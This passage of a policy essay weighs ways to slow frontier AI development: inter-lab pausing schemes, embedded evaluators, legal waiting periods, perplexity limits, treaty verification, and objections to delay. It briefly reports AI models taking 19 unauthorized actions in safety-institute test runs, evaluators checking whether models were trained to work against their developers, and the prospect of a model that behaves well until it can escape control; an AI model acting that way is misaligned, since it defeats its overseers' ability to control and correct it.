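Many of the signatories run the labs' research. They include Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

The signatories don't agree about what they want, though. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean W. Ball, another signatory, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate that is still much faster than today's. That makes sense to someone who expects automation to speed up AI research tenfold and would like to limit the increase to threefold, but someone who thinks the present pace is already too fast would hardly call it a slowdown. The letter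 is good evidence that people inside the labs want a way to slow AI development, but poor evidence of how much they would slow it.

### Agreements between companies

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by the governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme for a joint pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed these tests, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

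Because a test result triggers the pause, no lab has to guess whether its rivals intend to slow down. A lab that finds something dangerous also has less reason to hide it, since its rivals must stop too. But labs could avoid pausing by running weak tests. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a formal agreement, a single auditor who tests every lab's models, and a legal duty to pause. A shared auditor would make it much harder for labs to get away with weak tests. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI's models, so two of the leading labs already share an auditor. To complete the scheme, each would have to promise to stop when the other's model failed.

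A deal between two labs would not bind the others. When Anthropic suggested a joint slowdown in June, Scientific American quoted a skeptic who said, "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk has since written that "Dario is right", but he outlined no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

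Alaga and Schuett considered antitrust law a particular obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and courts don't readily accept safety as an excuse. In the 1970s, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. There is good reason to be strict, because competitors who agree to hold back a technology may be protecting themselves instead of the public. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

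The legal risk depends on what the labs agree to do. They can lobby together for a law, and they can probably share incident reports or develop common tests, provided each decides for itself how to act on the results. If they agreed to release nothing for three months, or to cap how fast their models improve, they would be much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Even a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same might look like an invitation to collude.

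Amodei wants the US government to issue an antitrust waiver so that competitors can talk, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Two existing procedures might also help. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and tell the companies whether it intends to sue, although private plaintiffs could still sue. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, which give them a defense against antitrust claims. Both procedures depend on the administration's cooperation, but a lab loses very little by asking. A lab that blames antitrust law for its failure to coordinate should be able to show what it asked for and what answer it got.

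### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs that made a deal would also need someone to check that everyone was keeping it. For this, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access, much as banking supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. They would examine both the finished models and how the lab trains them. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

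Anthropic has so far gone further. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

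On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test claims, for example that training didn't encourage the models to work against their developers. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still tell readers that it refused.

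Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organization is suing OpenAI. But Mowshowitz, who praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators, also concludes that these terms fall short of Altman's promise.

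Evaluators can also have financial reasons to judge a lab leniently. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator Anthropic named, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will receive payment directly from it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a lab should do this work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that the labs give it free use of their models.

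Even well-chosen evaluators may not have enough time. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Checking when a training run started or which jobs used a new model would take far less time, and those may be the main facts an evaluator needs for a simple agreement on pace.

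### A waiting period set by law

A law would reach labs that refuse to join a voluntary deal, and it would avoid most of the antitrust problem. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from building its successors without human involvement, and it would pace frontier progress more generally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei also insists that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

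Mowshowitz supports the first three elements but doubts that they would constrain companies enough. He expects that a company that wanted to reveal little could still satisfy a rule on risk reports. He also expects that mandatory tests wouldn't stop anything by themselves, because someone has to decide what counts as failing and be willing to stop a company that fails.

The speed limit is the most unusual of the five. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This is meant to slow a feedback loop. If each model speeds up work on its successor, the time between models could shrink from months to weeks, and nobody would have time to study one model before it helped build the next.

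Suppose a lab can't start its next model until it is allowed to use the last one. The table gives the months between successive models for different waiting periods, including the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 | 6.5 | 9 | 15 |
| One month | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |

A 90-day wait makes a six-month cycle 50% longer and a one-month cycle four times as long. It therefore restrains a lab relatively little while progress is slow, and much more if AI begins to build AI quickly. People who doubt that AI will speed up progress this way have less reason to oppose the rule, because they should expect it to have little effect. In practice the delay would be shorter than in the table, because the lab could keep using its older models while it waited.

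Labs could try to get around the rule by dividing one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable", or by using a model for research before declaring its training finished. The law would have to define when the wait starts, and evaluators would need to see the records. Even then, the wait only gives people time to study a model. If they found a problem on day 89, the agency would have to be ready to use its power to extend the wait.

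### Limits measured in perplexity

Altman and Brockman published their proposal for rising limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI thinks the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. The plans differ mainly in who decides, since Amodei wants a law and Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared between labs.

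A week earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki had explained how to measure such a limit. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower score. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50% every time would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

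GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. When OpenAI reached about 0.76, its model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that labs agree not to go below a certain score until they have made a concrete advance in safety, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

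He admits that the measure has serious weaknesses. Scores are hard to compare between labs, and OpenAI's come from its own code, which outsiders don't have. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly improves a model's abilities without improving its score. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made until late 2025.

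An outside evaluator could solve part of the comparison problem by testing every lab's models on the same unpublished text. That wouldn't measure reasoning, so a limit would need other tests, as Pachocki and OpenAI both accept. A METR employee, speaking for himself, still thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because labs are getting more out of the same computers. Until somebody proposes a first limit or a date, a lab can endorse the idea without changing anything it does. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki hasn't proposed either.

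### Pacing in one country

The most detailed plan for an American law comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week after the employees' letter, sets out four options. The quickest is to make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training better models. The group thinks the government could impose this as a stopgap with almost no preparation.

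The second option would let some development continue. Companies might have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Inspectors would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research. Rather than have them classify the work, the group suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A lab that misused this share to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could also use.

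But labs wouldn't want to use their best methods in experiments they had to publish, so the safety research might be less relevant to their real models. The group would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if labs spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

The third option is a stricter version of Amodei's waiting period. Labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then normally get each model before the lab could use it to build the next one.

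In the long run, the group would prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might require each company to keep that risk below 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk independently, their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. In the group's example, a takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk, and the United States could reduce that only to about 40% while staying ahead of China. The group acknowledges that this risk is still enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

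A limit on risk would reward a lab for using a safer design, whereas a limit on computing power only slows the lab down. But estimates of risk would depend on judgment, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A rule that every lab must use 70% of its computing power to serve customers would be harder to abuse.

None of this requires China's agreement at first. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and the U.S. government could speed up again if China got close. A lab can reasonably cite China as a reason to limit how long such a law lasts, but not as a reason to have no law.

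### What inspectors can count

Countries that agreed to slow down would have to check on each other without being able to trust each other's courts, companies or auditors. Chips are the easiest thing to count. Very few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow them from the factory to the buyer. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Amodei supports, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location.

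Large data centers are also hard to hide. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, and satellites can see the power lines and cooling equipment. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that an international agency could track computing power and energy use, and inspect any project above a certain size, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants.

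Inspectors who know how many chips a lab has can work out the largest training run it could have done. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could therefore use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train one model in that time.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. To train a large model from scratch, thousands of chips must exchange data constantly, while chips that serve customers can work in much smaller groups. Inspectors could monitor the traffic on a data center's cables, or countries could modify data centers to run only existing models. The AI Futures Project thinks such methods need rapid development before a treaty could rely on them. These methods would also be less useful against reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running a model on practice problems.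 And inspectors can't monitor chips a country has kept secret.

Nobody can yet measure how fast AI is improving itself. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup was too uncertain to establish whether Anthropic would have broken a hypothetical treaty limiting labs to 1.5 times their previous speed. McCandlish, who had full access to his company's data, wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up its research, ETV Bharat reports.

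Satellites can't detect better algorithms either. Suppose researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. After two years, a lab that keeps to a fixed limit could build a model that would once have required four times that limit. A treaty that limited only computing power would have to lower the limit regularly, or it would gradually stop restricting what labs could build.

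### The test ban and SALT

Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem. The United States and the Soviet Union spent years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on inspections. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance but couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In July 1963 the two countries and Britain met in Moscow, left underground tests out of the ban, and finished a treaty in less than two weeks.

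The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But both superpowers kept testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. France and China did not join, and both tested in the atmosphere after the treaty was signed.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969 and led to a first agreement in 1972. The agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side because each could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. But satellite images couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. Both countries fitted more warheads to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing.

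A second agreement, signed in 1979, dealt with this through a counting rule. If either country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several, so nobody had to look inside. The US Senate never approved the agreement, but both sides mostly kept to its limits for years. An AI treaty could borrow the rule by counting every data center that could train a frontier model as if it were training one, unless its owner let inspectors confirm otherwise.

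These cases suggest that rivals can agree fairly quickly on things they can check from outside, and then compete on whatever the agreement leaves out. A limit on large training runs would probably push labs to put more effort into algorithms and reinforcement learning. The limit might still be worth having if it slowed progress, but governments would need to keep revising it. SALT took two and a half years to produce its first agreement, and members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that can fully automate software engineering.

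An AI agreement also has a danger that the test ban didn't. If countries kept buying chips while a treaty stopped them from training better models, they could use the whole stock to race ahead as soon as the treaty collapsed. AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this, but a country would have to be very confident in a treaty to put its most valuable computers at risk.

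### What governments have done

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Axios reported that he had said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He later said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The Associated Press reported on September 29 that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that same day with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not limit the pace of development.

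The accord has had some effect. OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as a way of keeping it. But OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access, and Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from that promise to the accord's weaker one. A voluntary standard can also lead companies to expect less of themselves.

The administration has been more willing to talk to China. After Trump met Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Amodei applauded the incident channel in a footnote to his November essay. Exchanging warnings about accidents is a much smaller step than limiting AI, but such steps can come before limits. Washington and Moscow agreed to set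 up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban.

According to Infobae, Amodei eventually wants to negotiate a speed limit on recursive self-improvement with authoritarian governments. He compares it to the SALT arms talks and considers it right at the edge of what is possible. He is probably right about the difficulty, since neither side can measure what it would be limiting. They would have a better chance with a rule about dates, such as a waiting period, or about the size of training runs. Inspectors would still need access to the data centers, which neither side has offered.

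### What is still open to the labs

As of December 2026, a verified worldwide halt isn't available. Governments don't have the inspection tools it would need, and the American president opposes even slowing AI development. A lab can truthfully say that it couldn't have obtained a halt in 2026 by asking for one.

An American law was blocked, but it is still possible. Nothing about the technology prevents Congress from imposing a waiting period or reserving computing power for customers. Trump would have to sign the law, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. He could change his mind after another serious incident. A lab that says a law is impossible and puts little effort into getting one passed is helping to keep it blocked.

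The labs have much less excuse for not trying steps that don't depend on Congress or China. OpenAI and Anthropic could each ask the Justice Department to review a plan for both to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, with METR checking the logs. They could give METR the same access in both companies. They could publish the results of a small, fixed share of their safety research on AI Futures Project's terms, and invite Chinese experts to test inspection equipment at one data center. Some of these steps might fail, and together they might gain only months. But premise 4 requires that no safer alternative be available, and a lab can't yet claim this if it hasn't tried the modest alternatives.

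## The case against slowing down

A duty to seek a coordinated slowdown makes sense only if the slowdown would be better than the race. Some people think it would be worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a long delay could do more harm than good to people now alive. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, thinks a slowdown would mostly benefit the companies asking for it. Sacks also fears that China would win the race, but that objection applies only to a slowdown that leaves China out.

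### What a year's delay would cost

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that people could control might cure all diseases and reverse aging. So never building it isn't a safe choice for people alive today either.

If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, a slowdown that made every cure arrive a year later would let about 31 million people die who could have lived. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would be about 260 times as bad, counting every life equally and ignoring future generations. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the delay has to lower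 the chance by more than about 0.8 points.

Waiting looks worse under Bostrom's own assumptions. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. But by the same arithmetic, building an AI that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years would also be justified, which hardly anyone would accept.

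Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. In a simplified version of his model, the answer depends on how each year's drop in risk compares with the loss to people who die while waiting. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by two percentage points. But people who die during that year lose an 80% chance of a much longer life. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, so the loss is also two points (0.8 × 2.5%), and waiting gains nothing.

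Carlsmith uses 0.75%, close to the share of people who die each year. At that rate, the loss is only 0.6 points, and waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 7%, which takes nearly ten years. Bostrom gets his higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years people have left, but most of those deaths will come late in that period. Carlsmith's rate is therefore better for a delay of a year or two.

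Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but Carlsmith thinks ignoring them in a decision like this is a glaring moral omission. Delay could harm them too, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilization in the meantime. Carlsmith puts that risk at roughly 0.1% a year. On that estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

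A slowdown also wouldn't postpone every benefit. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's models and finding new uses for them even if companies stopped building stronger ones tomorrow. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes a similar point about the AI Futures Project's plan, which would pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's reporter thinks current AI could produce years of growth, given enough data centers. But existing models probably can't reverse aging, so this reply works better for ordinary medicine than for the benefits Bostrom cares about most.

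People also differ in how long they can wait. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Most Americans seem to want AI to advance more slowly. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites a poll in which 67% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But Americans are much richer than most of the world, and the respondents weren't choosing between a slowdown and a cure for their own illness.

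Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then wait between a few months and a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers will learn most from the real system. A lab that followed this advice would still need its rivals to wait at the same time. Rivals find it hardest to trust each other when AGI is close, so the lab would have to seek an agreement early. Bostrom's argument therefore changes when labs should slow down, but they still have a duty to prepare for it.

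### Cartels and capture

The day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argued that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and didn't need anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". If they demanded their preferred regulations first, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

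The worry about a cartel is reasonable. If the leading labs agreed to release new models half as often, each could sell its old models for longer and spend less on replacing them. Customers would get worse products for their money even if every lab sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

Regulation can also protect established companies from new competitors. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Audits are a fixed cost, so a $20 million audit that is trivial for a lab with $50 billion in revenue would ruin a startup with $10 million. Sacks also objects to the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He calls government approval of models a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where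 drivers wait in line for their licenses.

These problems depend on what an agreement or law restricts. Thresholds like the one in SB 53 can spare startups, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A waiting period that applied only to models more capable than any rival's would actively help challengers, because it would slow the leader while they caught up. The AI Futures Project's proposal to make labs use most of their computing power to serve customers would increase supply, whereas a cartel restricts it.

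Sacks is right that the leading companies can gain some time without permission. But Forlini (2026) reported in October, in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, that Meta had caught up, so Anthropic and OpenAI can't gain much time by themselves. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law might forbid such an agreement, so the companies might need legal clearance to follow his advice.

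Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks labs don't need an agreement, because competition and the fear of lawsuits already give each one enough reason to be careful. He points out that Meta delayed its Muse agent to improve security without asking anyone else to wait (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs, also says market forces are enough, and that a company unsure of its product's safety should pause (Point.md, *Meta и Nvidia выступили против скоординированного замедления ИИ*).

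That is a good argument about harms a company can pay for. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed its apps to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. A lab worth $1 trillion has the same financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion disaster as a $100 trillion one. Competition helps with flaws that customers notice, but a model that behaves well until it can escape control might sell well.

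### Companies setting their own pace

Karpf, who studies technology and politics, shares Sacks's suspicion of the labs but wants the government to do more. In September 2026 he argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but clearly secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

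Karpf mainly criticizes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf expects evaluators who lack that power to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what a lab employee earns for the same work will eventually apply for a job at the lab.

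The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that personal ties could compromise evaluators. It reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties haven't stopped METR from publicly correcting Anthropic's risk reports. Still, a government that licensed evaluators could keep the labs from choosing their own.

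In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would make evaluators mandatory, which answers part of Karpf's criticism. But Karpf also objects to companies shaping the laws that bind them, and the narrow bill that Anthropic had been promoting until it leaked in October supports that objection. Karpf's argument counts against a slowdown that companies run themselves, and if he is right, a lab has to accept rules it didn't write.

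### Who would hold the brake

If companies shouldn't control the pace, officials would probably have to, and they could abuse that power too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. The investor Marc Andreessen says Biden officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026). That is only his recollection, but a government that could block any model could use that power to reward friends or punish critics. Bostrom adds that a pause that exempted national security might move the most dangerous work into the military.

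Carlsmith worries about this more than any other side effect of slowing down. He is fairly comfortable with national regulators, because an agency can block a technology without owning it. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them.

He thinks the problem is much harder between rival countries. Inspectors who judge whether an American model is safe might need to see the secrets behind it, and American officials would assume that anything they showed Chinese inspectors would reach Beijing. Countries might then merge their projects into one, or a single country might enforce the rules through military dominance. Either would concentrate enormous power. Checking that nobody was secretly improving algorithms could also require frightening amounts of surveillance.

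But racing also concentrates power. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, note that faster AI progress could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use. If AI progress becomes four times as fast and a company keeps its models private for three months, the public will be behind by as much progress as now takes a year. Anyone who fears concentrated power has to compare the regulator with the company it would restrain. That comparison favors a regulator that can only say no, has to give reasons a court can review, and loses its powers after a few years unless the legislature renews them. The comparison also counts strongly against putting all AI development into one project.

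### Pauses that last too long or end too suddenly

A temporary pause might become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a forum essay, sees a considerable chance that society will impose an indefinite ban in practice, and cites earlier technology bans that governments may never lift. Bostrom shares this worry and thinks a permanent ban would be a disaster because everyone now alive would die of something other than AI. A law could guard against this by expiring on a fixed date unless supporters won a new vote to extend it.

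Carlsmith thinks a pause lasting decades would be very hard to sustain. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers need a lot of computing power for experiments, but he still thinks enforcement would get harder every year.

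The same improvements could cause trouble when the pause ends. Suppose it lasts two years, during which algorithms improve at the rate Carlsmith cites and the labs' stock of chips doubles every year. Better algorithms would make each chip eight times as useful, and the labs would have four times as many chips, so they could suddenly train models with 32 times as much effective computing power. People would have no chance to get used to intermediate models or learn from their smaller accidents.

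This is a good objection to a pause that ends all at once. Under the same assumptions, the labs would have gained the same 32-fold increase without a pause, but gradually. A law could make the increase after a pause more gradual by letting effective computing power double at most once every six months, which would spread it over two and a half years. But labs would push hard to remove the limit, since whoever used the stored chips first could gain a large lead. Pacing avoids much of the problem because new models keep appearing. Carlsmith likewise prefers checks at each new level of capability to a single long pause.

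### Doubts about the danger

Sacks said in May 2025 that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, but that people had hyped it "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) explains that Sacks saw steady improvement and healthy competition where others had predicted disaster. Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

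Sacks's claim is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face. Freedom Bunker reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorized actions by AI models in 122 test runs in late July 2026. These incidents are evidence that companies already have trouble controlling their models, though they don't show that AI is about to kill everyone. In September, Sacks said he would support the labs if what they had seen in unreleased models scared them enough to slow down.

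Fist and Khan raise more careful doubts. They think AI is clearly getting better at AI research, and cite a simple METR forecast that it will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But they think it is unclear how much this will speed up progress, because labs might run short of computing power or data, or get diminishing returns from further research.

Someone who thinks the risk is small has a good reason to oppose delay. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the delay lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 0.4 needed in the earlier example. Carlsmith criticizes advocates who would want a pause even at a risk that low, or who would continue one until somebody proved AI safe. But labs whose leaders put the risk at 10% or more can't oppose delay on the grounds that the risk is small.

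### Building the brakes first

Doubt about the danger is a weaker reason to oppose preparing for a slowdown than to oppose the slowdown itself. Fist and Khan want the United States to develop the means of pacing now and use them only if AI research becomes dangerous. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that pacing will become necessary, and that it would then lower the risk by five percentage points. Having the option would lower the risk by half a percentage point on average, and preparing it wouldn't delay any medicines.

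In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. They would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They favor policies that have few drawbacks if the danger never comes, don't put careful labs at a disadvantage, and don't create an apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. Such policies include better information for the government and technology for verifying agreements between rivals.

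Preparing a way to slow AI development carries some risk, because officials could misuse it more easily once it exists. A company could also support preparation forever to avoid ever slowing down. Thresholds set in advance help with both problems, because they limit when officials can act and make it obvious when a company is stalling.

Carlsmith is more favorable to slowing down. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for several years. In the actual world, he is fairly hopeful about national rules and thinks an international agreement might hold for at least a few years. He expects those years to be the most useful for safety research. He also accepts that further restraint could eventually do more harm than good, even if AI still posed a significant risk.

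He is most critical of opponents who admit that slowing down might be the only way for humanity to survive, yet refuse to prepare to slow down. He summarizes their position in that case as "our plan is to die".

### Which objections would release a lab

An objection to one kind of slowdown gives a lab a reason to propose another kind. The lab still has a duty to seek a slowdown unless the objection applies to every available kind.

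| Objection | What it counts against | Would it release a lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs more than the safety it gains | Any slowdown beyond the break-even point | Yes, beyond that point |
| The danger is too small or too distant | Any slowdown now | From slowing now, but probably not from preparing |
| The labs would form a cartel | Private deals that limit products or raise prices | No |
| Big companies would capture the regulator | Rules that burden newcomers most | No |
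| Companies shouldn't set the pace | Voluntary schemes the labs control | No, it should support public rules |
| The power to block AI is dangerous | Unchecked or centralized control | Only if every workable design were worse than the race |
| A pause could become permanent | Pauses with no end date | No |
| Stored-up progress would come all at once | Pauses that end abruptly | No |

A critic could answer that although each flaw might be fixable, legislators will miss some of them, and the labs have to judge the slowdown they would actually get. Suppose a good law would lower the risk by five percentage points and a botched one would raise it by three. Seeking a law is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting a good one is above 37.5%. The labs can raise that chance, because they know more than almost anyone about which rules would work, and legislators listen to them.
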